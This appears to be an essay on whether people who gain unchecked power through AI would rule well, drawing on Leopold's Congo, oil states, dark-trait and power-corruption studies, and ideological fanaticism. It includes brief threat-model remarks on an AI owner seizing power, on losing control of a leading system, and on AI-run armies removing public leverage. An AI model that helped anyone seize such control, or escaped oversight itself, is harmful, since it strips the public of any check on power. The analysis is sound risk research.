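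Bueno de Mesquita thinks that governments at home restrained most colonisers at least modestly, so their atrocities never reached the level of Leopold's. But Brittain, in *Colonialism and the Predatory State in the Congo*, writes that the Germans in Cameroon, the Portuguese in Angola and the French in Congo-Brazzaville copied Leopold's rubber system, and that the death rate there was similarly devastating. France was a republic whose leaders needed the support of many French voters, but this did little for Africans who had no vote. This is consistent with selectorate theory, which predicts that rulers will treat well only the people whose support they need.

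The rubber system did lasting harm. In *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, Lowes and Montero compared places on either side of the borders of rubber concessions in the north of Leopold's Congo. Officials had drawn these borders arbitrarily, so the places were probably much alike beforehand. The study found that exposure to the concessions caused significantly worse education, wealth and health, and that the effects persist today. This is strong evidence of the system's effects, though it doesn't show why Leopold chose it.

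Leopold depended on Congolese labour for his rubber, but this didn't protect the Congolese, because his men could force them to work. Being needed helps people only if they can withhold what the ruler needs. Forethought's essay on convergence points out that many groups won better treatment partly by protesting and striking, which farmed chickens cannot do, however much the farms need them. Developers could also design digital minds that never complain. A ruler with enough machines would not need forced labour, so AI could remove one motive for cruelty as well as one motive for good government.

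Someone who knew only Leopold's record in Belgium would have expected him to rule the Congo decently. His case shows how badly an observer can misjudge a ruler, though one case can't show how most rulers would behave with unchecked power. Even in the Congo, Leopold's power had limits. The journalist Edmund Morel worked out from trade records that great wealth was leaving the country while almost nothing but weapons went in. In 1908 foreign opinion and the Belgian parliament forced Leopold to give up the Congo, but nobody could force out a ruler who controlled the whole world in this way.

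### States that live off oil

Oil can give a ruler a large income without much help from his citizens. A government funded by taxes has a reason to build schools and roads, because they help people earn more and so pay more tax, while one funded by oil mainly has to get the oil to a port. Selectorate theory predicts that rulers with oil income are especially likely to shrink the coalition they rely on when someone threatens their power, because they can afford to fight the threat or buy it off.

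Many resource-rich countries are poor and badly governed, a pattern economists call the resource curse. But a badly governed country may get most of its revenue from oil because it has little other industry to tax, in which case bad government causes the dependence on oil rather than the reverse. Comparing the same countries before and after they find oil avoids part of this problem. Masi and Ricciuti did this in 2019 and found that most states became less democratic after a discovery, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

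Norway is the usual example of a country that stayed democratic despite its oil wealth. Oil provides about 30 per cent of its government's revenue, and its oil fund holds over $300,000 per citizen. But Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil.

Autocracies differ a great deal too. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. Both earned slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell 94 per cent, from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell 59 per cent, from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept most of the resource income.

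Resource income can't explain the difference, since the two countries had similar amounts. Eibl and Hertog think the threat of revolt explains it. In their view, most of the Gulf monarchies, and Oman especially, built welfare states because their rulers feared their subjects. Two countries are too few to prove this, but the comparison fits the idea that rulers look after people who could remove them. It also means that oil income alone doesn't lead rulers to neglect their people.

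### Whether income from AI would have the same effect

The intelligence curse argument is that AI would affect governments as oil does, but more strongly. As in gradual disempowerment, governments would no longer need their citizens as taxpayers. They would collect most of their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use AI, so better schools would no longer bring in more tax. This would be a very large change, since taxes on companies made up only 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. The effect would be stronger than with oil because a state that ran on AI would not need people to run its ministries and guard its rulers, as an oil state does, and its source of revenue would not eventually run out.

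One reader, commenting on *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that makes this argument, objects that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to show that good institutions alone prevent the curse. The reader also finds it implausible that AI would become able to do every job and then stop improving, leaving a handful of owners with systems of about equal ability. Both points have some force. If the strongest system kept improving, its owner might take over, or lose control of it, long before neglect of schools made much difference. That would be a different danger, but it would give ordinary people no more bargaining power.

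Competition is another difference between AI and oil. The owner of an oil field knows roughly what it is worth, but an AI system can lose value when a rival builds a better or cheaper one. This competition could keep profits low and pass much of the benefit on to customers. That would help people with money to spend, but it wouldn't restore the wages of people whose work AI had replaced or give a government any new reason to invest in them.

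Oman's example is encouraging because it suggests that rulers might share the income from AI for fear of revolt. But they could stop once automated police and armies made revolt hopeless. Norway's system looks more secure, because voters can remove a government that keeps the oil money for itself. The same check would work for AI income only if elections still decided who held power once AI ran the police and the army.

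### How much past conduct reveals about a ruler

The Mormon Church's retreat from polygamy showed that outside pressure can produce good conduct. Rulers who depend on supporters are also under pressure, so a record of good government is weak evidence of how they would behave if they needed nobody. Likewise, if the head of an AI company treats employees generously while they could leave for a competitor, that is weak evidence of how they would be treated if the company no longer needed them.

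Some leaders have chosen not to seek more power when they could have. George Washington declined to seek a third term, and most of his successors followed his example. Such restraint is some evidence of good character, but Washington depended on Congress, the states and the army, and nobody knows what he would have done if he hadn't.

Bueno de Mesquita thinks it is hard to tell whether a democratic leader is really civic-minded, and that it probably doesn't matter, since such leaders have to act as if they were. It would matter a great deal if AI freed a leader from needing anyone. The most useful evidence would then be how the leader had treated people who could neither help nor harm them, such as prisoners or foreigners without powerful friends. This evidence is imperfect, because a leader who expects others to find out may behave well just to look good. Leopold hid what he was doing in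 the Congo for years while Belgians credited him with reforms at home.

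## Whether power attracts bad people or makes people worse

Powerful people often behave badly. Two common explanations are selection, in which worse people are more likely to reach the top, and corruption, in which holding power makes people worse. They could both be true, but they call for different remedies. If selection is the main problem, a society could protect itself by screening candidates for high office, or even by drawing rulers by lot. Those measures would not be enough if corruption is the main problem, because a kind and honest person with unlimited power would still be dangerous.

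The records of real leaders rarely show whether power attracted bad people or made people worse. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* that corrupt people may seek power, so finding more corruption among the powerful doesn't show that power caused it. A ruler's conduct can also get worse while their values stay the same. As selectorate theory predicts, autocrats may govern well only until they are secure, and an observer would then probably conclude that power had corrupted them.

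### Dark traits

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that malevolent people in power are a serious danger to the long-term future. They describe malevolence using four "dark traits" that psychologists have studied extensively. Machiavellian people manipulate and deceive others for their own ends and care little about morality. Narcissists overestimate their own importance and need excessive admiration. Psychopaths are bold and impulsive, and lack empathy and guilt. Sadists enjoy making others suffer.

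People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others, and low on altruism, humility and honesty. Some psychologists therefore propose a general "dark factor", much as general intelligence is supposed to explain why people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. People have these traits to different degrees. Many flatter their bosses or enjoy a political opponent's embarrassment, but very few would kill an old friend to consolidate their power. Althaus and Baumann call people malevolent only if they score very high on at least some of these traits. In a later forum post, Althaus lists fanatical ideology as a separate danger.

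Existing scales don't quite measure how dangerous someone would be in power. One widely used psychopathy checklist has 20 items in two groups. The first covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the second covers impulsiveness, sudden anger and a lack of realistic goals. Someone who scores high on the first and low on the second is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both, because self-control helps them plan and avoid getting caught. Most research on psychopaths uses prison inmates, so psychologists know least about those who stay out of prison, who are also the most likely to gain power.

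### The case from Hitler, Stalin and Mao

Stalin repeatedly turned on former comrades and friends, gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao gave similar instructions and enjoyed watching torture. Hitler ordered his men to hang the 1944 assassination plotters with piano wire and film their deaths. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that Hitler "loved the film and had it shown over and over again". All three spent enormous resources on personality cults. They were responsible for several of the worst atrocities in history, so Althaus and Baumann think more malevolent autocrats tend to do more harm.

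Althaus and Baumann caution that historians and journalists may notice signs of cruelty in leaders who caused great harm and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. A dead ruler's personality is also hard to judge because nobody can test it. Bueno de Mesquita describes Mao as someone who seems to have wanted to help the poor but had terrible ideas, while the biographies that Althaus and Baumann cite describe a man who took pleasure in torture. Both descriptions could be accurate.

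Even if the correlation is real, political instability or extremist ideology might explain the atrocities better. Althaus and Baumann accept that ideologies have probably influenced history much more than leaders' personalities have. They also say there is only fairly weak evidence that malevolent leaders increase wider dangers, such as great-power war.

One reply is to compare leaders who held similar beliefs. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism and ran the same state, but did much less harm. This suggests that personality matters, but Khrushchev also had less freedom to do harm than Stalin did. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from office in 1964, which Stalin's colleagues never managed to do.

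People often fail to recognise malevolent leaders in time. The British prime minister Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for too long. His successor, Winston Churchill, said he was not making the same mistake about Stalin. President Truman also expected Stalin to keep his agreements. Some of these remarks may have been diplomatic rather than sincere, but many famous writers and philosophers with no alliance to protect also praised Hitler, Stalin or Mussolini.

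### Dark traits among ordinary leaders

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined results from 92 samples and found only a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. Some newspapers have reported that one in five chief executives is a psychopath, but Credé said in a 2018 Iowa State University press release that there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

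The correlation appeared in men and was largely absent in women. Women with psychopathic tendencies also received worse ratings as leaders, while men with the same tendencies received slightly better ones. In a plain-language account of the work, Landay and Harms conclude that organisations completely fail to screen out such men, even though employees strongly dislike working for psychopathic leaders. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* describes a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that linked psychopathy to holding more leadership positions, but not to higher peer ratings as an informal leader. Psychopathic people may therefore be better at getting appointed as leaders than at earning their colleagues' respect.

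*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) pooled 18 samples with 3,131 people. The correlation between narcissism and emerging as a leader was 0.12, or 0.16 after correcting for measurement error, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.18 when people had known each other for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known each other longer. These estimates are too uncertain to establish a decline, but they fit an earlier study of discussion groups that met over several weeks. Members of those groups at first described the narcissists among them as confident and entertaining, but by the end described them as hostile and arrogant.

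Narcissists seem to become leaders because they are outgoing. When Grijalva and colleagues held extraversion constant, the effect of narcissism fell to about zero (−0.03). But because narcissism and extraversion correlate at 0.55, a group that chooses outgoing leaders will still end up with more narcissistic leaders than it would by choosing at random. Narcissism also correlated at 0.29 with people's ratings of their own leadership, but at only 0.04 with their supervisors' ratings.

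Other studies link dark traits to how people behave at work. In *No Regard for Those Who Need It*, leaders' psychopathy scores correlated at 0.24 with how self-serving their subordinates thought they were. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 245 samples with nearly 44,000 people and found that those high in Machiavellianism or psychopathy did consistently worse work. So organisations often have a selfish reason to keep such people out, but they still don't do it very well.

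These studies provide little evidence about heads of state. Twelve of the 18 samples on narcissism and leadership consisted of undergraduates. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a review of research in organisations, notes that most studies rely on surveys in which people describe themselves at a single point in time. A clever manipulator can lie on a questionnaire, so the true correlation could be higher than the measured one. There is also little evidence on politicians. Althaus and Baumann cite a study in which experts rated politicians with autocratic tendencies significantly higher on dark traits than the average politician, but they warn that the experts may have been biased.

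### How much a weak correlation matters at the top

Even a weak correlation between a dark trait and rising to power could matter if selection is severe enough. Suppose each person has one score for the trait and another that combines everything that determines how high they rise, from talent to luck. If the two scores have a joint normal distribution, in which each follows a bell curve, a person's expected dark-trait score is the correlation multiplied by their rising score, with both scores measured in standard deviations from the mean.

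The top one in a million people have an average rising score about 4.95 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between rising scores and dark-trait scores is 0.1, their average dark-trait score is about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean (0.1 × 4.95), higher than about 69 per cent of the population. If the correlation is 0.3, their average is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 93 per cent. The table also gives the share of these people with very high dark-trait scores.

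| Correlation with rising | Average dark-trait score of the top one in a million | Share more than 2 standard deviations above the mean | Share more than 3 standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.16 | 0.8 | 11% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 29% | 5.6% |

At a correlation of 0.1, most people at the top would be fairly ordinary, but extreme scores would be more than four times as common among them as in the general population. At 0.3, extreme scores would be about forty times as common. Even stricter selection would add little. The top one in a billion would average 0.6 standard deviations above the mean at a correlation of 0.1, and 1.8 at 0.3. The size of the correlation therefore matters much more than whether the person runs a large company or the whole world.

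Nobody has measured this correlation among people who rise that far, and it probably depends on how they rise. Althaus and Baumann point out that reluctance to betray or murder rivals is a serious disadvantage in a revolution or a lawless state, so the correlation there could be much higher than in a business school. They think democracies probably select more trustworthy leaders, in which case the correlation in democracies could be close to zero or even negative.

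The calculation also assumes that the relationship stays linear up to the most extreme scores, but Landay and colleagues found small curved relationships. Landay and Harms suggest that a moderate level of psychopathic tendencies may be best for a leader, since boldness helps with hard decisions but recklessness and nastiness do not. If the most callous people tend to fail before they reach the top, the table's figures for extreme scores are too high.

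Finally, the calculation covers people who reach the top of existing institutions, but someone who takes over a country must also be willing to do so. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he describes as a rough research note, Davidson (2025) expects whoever seizes power for a small group to be a "pretty self-obsessed dark-triad kind of person" (the dark triad is the first three dark traits, without sadism). Willingness to seize power could select for dark traits more strongly than reaching the top does. Suppose 6.5 per cent of the people in a position to seize power have very high dark-trait scores, as in the row for a correlation of 0.1. If 10 per cent of them would do it and only 1 per cent of the others would, about 41 per cent of those who seized power would have very high scores. These percentages are invented, but they show that reassuring studies of chief executives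 don't tell us much about people who carry out coups.

Choosing rulers by lot would avoid both filters. Althaus and Baumann suggest that hereditary monarchy would too, because heirs should be as likely to be malevolent as anyone else. This is doubtful, since they also say that dark traits are partly genetic, and many dynasties began with someone who took power by force. Leopold II inherited the Belgian throne, but he actively sought control of the Congo, so even his case involves some selection.

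Screening would be difficult. Questionnaires are easy to cheat on, and a charming candidate may have fooled or bribed the colleagues who provide references. Althaus and Baumann hope for tests that people can't manipulate, perhaps based on brain scans, but these don't yet exist. Even a good test would make many mistakes if malevolent people are rare. Suppose 1 in 100 candidates is malevolent and a test is right 90 per cent of the time. Out of 10,000 candidates, it would flag 90 malevolent people and 990 others, so only about 8 per cent of the people it flagged would be malevolent. Governments could also use such a test as an excuse to exclude their opponents.

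### Experiments on holding power

Experimenters can separate corruption from selection by giving people power at random. In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis studied people acting as managers in a simulated organisation. According to Bendahan and colleagues, his work suggests that power makes people feel entitled, emotionally detached and more interested in serving themselves. Later experiments by Adam Galinsky and others suggest that powerful people are more likely to ignore advice and less likely to consider other people's perspectives. Leaders could therefore do harm without wanting to, because they may not notice how their decisions affect subordinates.

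Many experiments on power ask people only to remember or imagine having it. Participants may guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly. Imagining power may also be quite different from having it, and usually little or nothing is at stake. Bendahan and colleagues therefore gave people real power over other people's money.

Their first experiment involved 478 students at a Swiss business school. The researchers randomly made 162 of them leaders and assigned each leader either one or three followers, who were in the same room but had no say. Leaders chose anonymously how to distribute points, which the students later exchanged for money. With one follower, the leader started with 220 points and the follower with 190. The leader could leave things as they were, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders could also gain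 150 points while the follower lost 180. Taking points from followers always made the group poorer, because followers lost 6 points for every 5 the leader gained.

Leaders with one follower and three options had an estimated 39 per cent probability of choosing a harmful option. The probability was 61 per cent with three followers, 59 per cent with a fourth option, and 78 per cent with both. Because the researchers assigned these conditions at random, differences in the leaders' character can't easily explain the result.

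It is less clear that power itself was the cause. The researchers kept the followers' total loss the same when there were three of them, so each lost only a third as much. Leaders may have been more willing to take a little from three people than a lot from one. The fourth option also offered three times as much extra money, which can tempt more people even if their values stay the same. Real power often brings both of these changes, so the experiment is still relevant, but it shows that people with more opportunities take more, not that they have become worse people.

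The second experiment had 240 participants, of whom 168 acted as leaders in one of two games. Before the game, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. The harmful option was chosen by 3.3 per cent, while about 81 per cent said a leader should leave things as they were. The researchers then told the leaders these results, so they all knew what the group expected. The leaders made decisions over fifteen rounds. After the fifth round, 72 of them received two more followers, and after the tenth they also received an even more harmful option.

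Leaders behaved worst when they had more power and had started the game with high testosterone. Those who scored high on honesty in a personality test weeks earlier made fewer harmful choices at the start, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. This is among the more worrying results for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by choosing honest rulers, though it comes from a single afternoon's game with small sums of money.

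Mead et al. (2018) suggest that narcissism is the link between power and corruption. They argue that power makes people feel more entitled, and expect the effect to be strongest in people with high testosterone. If so, someone could score low on narcissism before taking office and high a few years later, and a test before their appointment would not detect the later rise.

### Whether power changes values or reveals them

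Power might also leave people's values unchanged and make it easier to act on them. Psychologists call a situation "weak" if it places few constraints on how people behave, and personality differences affect behavior more in weak situations. A strict boss and a kind boss may act alike if a union, a contract and a personnel department limit what both can do, but very differently without such limits.

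Several experiments support the view that power's effects depend on who holds it. DeCelles and colleagues found in 2012 that power made people more self-interested if being moral mattered little to how they saw themselves. In 2001 Chen and colleagues found something similar for people with an "exchange" orientation, who expect a return for what they give. In people with a "communal" orientation, who give according to need, power led to more responsible behaviour towards others. If such differences fully explain power's effects, power is dangerous only when the wrong people get it, and who gets it matters far more than how it changes them.

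The honesty result in the second Swiss experiment counts against that view. If power only revealed character, honest leaders should have stayed honest when they gained more power. The personality test may have measured honesty only under ordinary conditions, where honesty requires little sacrifice, and so didn't show how these people would respond to a larger temptation. If so, power did reveal their character, but nobody could have known it in advance, which is about as bad as corruption for someone deciding whom to trust with a great deal of power.

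Bendahan and colleagues offer a simple model in which both ideas have a place. A leader decides how much to take, x. Each unit adds l to the leader's own payoff, and the group accepts taking up to some amount n as fair. Beyond that, every further unit costs the leader c in guilt or discomfort. With more power, p, this cost falls. If L is what the leader starts with, the leader's total benefit is:

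U(x) = L + l·x − c(p) × max(x − n, 0)

The leader will take more than is fair only if l, the value of each extra unit to the leader, is greater than c(p), the guilt the leader feels per extra unit at power level p. Suppose l is 5. Someone whose c(p) is 6 will stop at the fair amount, but if power reduces it to 4, the same person will take as much as possible. The model allows for selection because people start with different values of c, and for corruption because power lowers c. It also shows how a small change in conscience could produce a large change in behaviour.

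### Whether cruelty would stop once power was secure

The leaders in these experiments resembled a ruler with total security in that their followers could neither identify nor punish them. Unlike such a ruler, they held power for less than a day and still wanted the money. A ruler who controlled the world's resources would gain very little from taking more, so in the model l would be close to zero and even a weak conscience would stop them.

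Davidson makes a similar point about how a person might behave after taking over the world. People with dark traits often treat others badly because it gets them something. A world leader with very advanced technology and material abundance would have less to gain from robbing or threatening people, and so might behave better once their power was secure, though they would not necessarily be generous.

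This is most plausible for Machiavellianism, since a manipulator who already has everything has little reason left to manipulate people. It is less plausible for the other traits. A narcissist could still want admiration from billions of people, and might use a large share of the world's resources to get it. Even if that involved no atrocities, it would fall far short of a near-best future. A psychopath without guilt has a c of zero, so even a tiny benefit would be reason enough to do harm. Abundance would remove many of these benefits, but probably not all. For example, if it were slightly cheaper to run digital minds in a way that made them suffer, someone who didn't care might do so on an enormous scale.

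Sadism and the desire for revenge are worse, because sadistic and vengeful people value another person's suffering for its own sake. Suppose the victims lose 6 from each unit of x, and a sadist values each point of their loss at 0.5. The sadist then gains 3 from every unit even if l is zero, and will continue unless guilt takes away more than that. Making the ruler richer doesn't change this. Davidson thinks humans are more likely than AI systems to do evil things out of sadism or revenge, and he considers this a major reason why a human takeover could be especially bad.

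History offers some evidence that powerful people can be cruel for no practical purpose. Hitler reportedly watched a film of the executions of the July 1944 plotters more than once. The plotters were already dead, and watching it in private couldn't have deterred anyone else. The story depends partly on Albert Speer, who had reasons after the war to make Hitler look worse than himself. Stalin's purges are harder to interpret. He may have enjoyed them, but he may also have believed that his old comrades would remove him if he didn't act first.

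Fear might therefore explain some of the cruelty of past dictators, and a completely secure ruler would have nothing to fear. But someone who has spent years looking for traitors may not stop when there are none left. Even with an army of loyal machines, such a ruler might keep imagining plots and punishing people for them.

No dictator has ever had total security, so nobody knows how often cruelty would continue under one who did. Most people who reach high office are probably not sadists, and a ruler might mellow with age or security. But Althaus and Baumann warn that nobody would be left to restrain a sadistic ruler who gained permanent control.

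## Whether conviction is more dangerous than cruelty: ideological fanaticism

A ruler who takes no pleasure in suffering can still cause a great deal of it if he is certain that his victims deserve it or that his cause requires it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) argues that this kind of certainty helped cause most of the worst atrocities since 1800, and that it could do far more harm if a fanatic used advanced AI to lock in his beliefs.

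### What counts as fanaticism

Under this definition, ideological fanaticism has three parts. First, fanatics are absolutely certain about both facts and morality. The Nazi leader Rudolf Hess declared that "the Führer is always right", and the Khmer Rouge, the communists who ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, taught that their organisation could not make mistakes. Second, fanatics divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them". Third, they are ready to use any means to win, including brutal violence.

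People can have more or less of each part of fanaticism, and the worst danger requires all three. A Nazi who considered his racial theories only probable could still change his mind. Strong moral conviction alone is not fanaticism. Martin Luther King Jr. held views radical for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, looked for allies across racial lines and opposed violence.

King is an easy case because he had none of the three characteristics. The American abolitionist John Brown is much harder. In 1856 he and his men killed five pro-slavery settlers in Kansas, and in 1859 he seized a federal armoury at Harpers Ferry, hoping to start a slave revolt. He was certain that God wanted slavery destroyed, and he was willing to kill for it. It is less clear whether he saw his enemies as irredeemably evil, since witnesses at his trial testified that he had treated his hostages well. So he was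 at least partly a fanatic, even though he was right to oppose slavery.

The definition concerns how people hold their beliefs, so it doesn't distinguish true creeds from false ones. That is reasonable for judging a future controller, because Brown would probably have been just as certain if he had been wrong, and a permanent ruler with that kind of certainty would never discover the mistakes in the rest of his creed. But slavery in the United States ended through a war, and a society that distrusted everyone who was certain and willing to fight would have distrusted some people who were right about slavery.

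Another hard case is someone who calculates that the long-term future could hold almost unlimited value and concludes that any means of securing it are justified. One reader of the essay raised this danger, and the authors share the concern. They recommend promoting classical liberalism rather than effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, partly because effective altruism could become fanatical. Someone who reasons this way might sacrifice people he doesn't hate, so hatred may be less essential to the danger than the definition implies.

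### How fanatics differ from sadists and conquerors

Hitler, Stalin and Mao seem to have combined fanaticism with dark traits, but many people have only one of the two. Fanatics are often willing to die for their cause, while people with dark traits mostly look after themselves. Many people with dark traits wish they didn't have them. Fanatics are more likely to approve of their beliefs on reflection and to want the whole world to conform to them.

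Fanaticism may also be easier to notice in advance. Hitler set out his racial theories and his readiness for violence in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he took power, and in 1906 Lenin called for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination". This suggests that power didn't cause these beliefs. But warnings are easy to find in the writings of people who later became dictators, and nobody has counted how many people wrote violent pamphlets but never hurt anyone.

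A conqueror wants land, wealth or obedience, and has no further reason to hurt people who submit. In practice conquerors are hard to distinguish from ideological fanatics, because they usually claim that some god or principle is on their side.

### The worst atrocities since 1800

Excluding pandemics and famines that nobody intended, Althaus and co-authors found 116 mass killing events since 1800 with more than 100,000 deaths each. The 116 events killed 266 million people, and the ten largest account for 181 million of them, or 68 per cent.

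They judged fanaticism, in the form of totalitarian communism, fascist ethno-nationalism or religious fundamentalism, to be among the handful of most important causes of eight of the ten. The eight include the killings under Stalin and Mao, the Second World War (which they divide into three entries), and the Taiping Rebellion, a holy war led by a self-proclaimed messiah in nineteenth-century China that killed over 20 million people. The other two are the First World War, which they attribute mainly to rivalry between great powers, and Leopold II's rule of the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed.

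They also classified the events that each killed more than 500,000 people (253 million in total), once by motive and once by type of regime.

| Who was responsible | Deaths | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| *By motive* | | |
| Fanatical actors | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% |
| *By regime* | | |
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
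| Democracies | under 8 million | under 3% |

About 15 per cent of the deaths fall into neither group by motive. The authors aren't historians and say they are unsure about many of the classifications. For some nineteenth-century events, including the Taiping Rebellion and the Congo, they had to include deaths from hunger and disease because the records are poor. Adjusting for world population would probably have put the Napoleonic Wars in the top ten and reduced the number of fanatical events there from eight to seven.

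A more serious problem is that an ideology can be present without being the reason for a killing. If Stalin purged his old comrades mainly because he feared them, the purges are evidence about insecure dictators, and only weak evidence about communism. The figures show that fanatical movements were involved in most mass killing since 1800, but not how many people would have died without those movements.

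### Objections to the count

The choice of 1800 as a starting date matters a great deal because it excludes the Mongol conquests, much of the European conquest of the Americas, and most of the deaths from the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed over 15 million people. One reader objected that abolishing fanaticism would stop the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. In response, the paper cites scholars who think Genghis Khan believed heaven had given him the right to rule the world. The reader found this weak because the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions, and the reader seems to be right. The paper's better reply is that a pure conqueror would have no reason to make anyone suffer forever and might be open to a bargain.

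The count also leaves out the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million. Adding both would raise the total to about 310 million, and the fanatical share would be about 56 per cent if neither famine counted as fanatical, or about 66 per cent if Mao's did. So these two omissions don't overturn the result, but they make colonial rule look much less deadly than it was.

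An Indonesian sociologist argued that people who consider themselves rational and benevolent can also do great harm. In 1965 and 1966, anti-communists in Indonesia killed between 500,000 and 1 million people, with encouragement and intelligence from Western governments. One of the essay's authors answered that fanatical anti-communism drove these killings, which violated liberal principles. Another reader pointed out that Marxists make the same excuse for communist regimes. The author replied that concentrating power in one party is part of Marxist-Leninist doctrine, whereas liberal states have courts, elections and a free press that help expose their crimes.

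That difference between the two systems is important, but it doesn't settle the question about the count. If everyone who kills people he considers evil is a fanatic, almost every mass killing is fanatical, and we learn very little from the finding.

The reader who mentioned Genghis Khan thinks that unequal power explains more than ideology does. European colonisers had much better weapons than the people they conquered, and would have taken their land with or without an ideology. The paper's reply is that wars are more likely between countries of similar strength, and that the years of American dominance from about 1990 to 2015 were unusually peaceful. This works for wars between states, but less well for the Holocaust or Stalin's purges, whose victims could not fight back. Anyone who gains permanent control will certainly have enough power to kill people who cannot fight back, so a great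 deal will depend on whether he has a reason to, which fanaticism can provide.

### What intended deaths reveal

The death count includes only intended deaths because its purpose is to show what rulers ultimately want. Advanced technology could end most deaths from disease, hunger and accidents. After that, what happens to people will depend mainly on what the powerful choose. Deliberate killings are much better evidence of those choices than famines that nobody wanted.

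But people also kill deliberately as a means to something else. The generals of the First World War would have preferred to win without fighting. The Holocaust is much stronger evidence of what its organisers ultimately wanted, because they kept murdering Jews even while Germany was losing the war and needed workers. Counting only killings that had little practical use would be a better way to predict what a secure ruler would do, but for most events on the list it would be very hard to judge how useful the killings were.

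A government that lets a province starve may not want anyone to die, but its neglect shows that it doesn't care very much. In a discussion of *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, an earlier post by Althaus, a commenter gave the example of factory farming, which made meat cheaper but morally worse. The cheapest way to control AI systems might likewise be painful for them. Althaus agreed that technology doesn't reliably make people more moral. He still worries more about people who want suffering for its own sake, because altruists could pay a selfish person to use a slightly more expensive painless method, but would find it much harder to make a deal with someone who thinks the pain is good.

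### How many people hold such views

Althaus and co-authors estimate that between 500 million and 1 billion people, or 6 to 12 per cent of humanity, could reasonably be called ideological fanatics. They rely mainly on surveys about support for violence. For example, a 2013 Pew Research Center survey of 39 countries implies that about 350 million Muslims support the death penalty for leaving Islam. Some of their other evidence is weaker. About a fifth of American adults agree that "God has called Christians to exercise dominion over all areas of American society", but a person can believe that without wanting to hurt anyone. Althaus and co-authors consider only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan to be clearly under fanatical rule. Together these countries have about 2 per cent of the world's population and 0.5 per cent of its economic output.

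The paper also reports an original survey about extreme punishment. The survey questioned 3,082 adults in six countries, and the analysis kept the 1,084 who passed attention checks and met other conditions. Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale. To count as seriously supporting eternal punishment, they had to agree with a statement, choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and say that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this.

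| Statement, in short | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If there were no hell, we should create one to punish all evil people | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people suffer forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

These numbers are alarming, but there are good reasons for caution. The participants took the survey online for money, and many of them gave inconsistent answers. In Pakistan, only 13 per cent of the sample met the conditions. Of those, 51 per cent agreed with the statement about hell, but only 10.5 per cent also gave matching answers to the other two questions. Some people may have read the questions quickly and meant only that they disapprove of evil. Agreeing with a survey statement is easy, and very few of these people would ever torture anyone. The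 paper points out that this might be less reassuring in future, because giving an order to a powerful AI system could be as easy as answering a survey.

Support for creating hell correlated with sadism at 0.25 and with answers to several questions about fanatical beliefs at 0.26 to 0.37. So conviction and cruelty are both associated with a wish for extreme punishment, but the survey doesn't show that either causes it.

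### Why fanatics might be worse in the long run

The argument that fanatics would be especially dangerous controllers has four premises:

1. Fanatics will permanently control at least some of the future's resources.
2. They will refuse compromises that leave room for other people's values.
3. They will refuse any reflection that might change their creed.
4. Some of them will think that many people deserve extreme suffering, and advanced AI will make it cheap to inflict.

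Fanatics have often gained power through coups and revolutions, as Lenin and Mao did. But they find it hard to build broad coalitions, and they drive away talented people, as Nazi Germany did with its Jewish scientists. The authors think fanaticism is more likely to die out completely than to conquer the world. But they find it plausible that fanatics will permanently keep a small part of it, especially if well-defended territory remains hard to attack. A small part could be enough to cause enormous suffering, since one per cent of the 20 billion galaxies that Moorhouse and MacAskill think humanity could reach is 200 million.

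Fanatics refuse to compromise because they hold what psychologists call sacred values, which people won't trade for anything else. In 1995 Yigal Amir assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin, who was willing to give up land that Amir believed God had promised to the Jews. Some creeds also can't coexist with others, even in principle. People who care only about happiness and people who care only about wisdom could build a society that is both happy and wise, but no society would satisfy both Nazis and Jews. Fanatics do sometimes make deals. Hitler signed a non-aggression pact with Stalin in 1939, then invaded the Soviet Union two years later, so it might be more accurate to say that other people can't rely on fanatics to keep their agreements.

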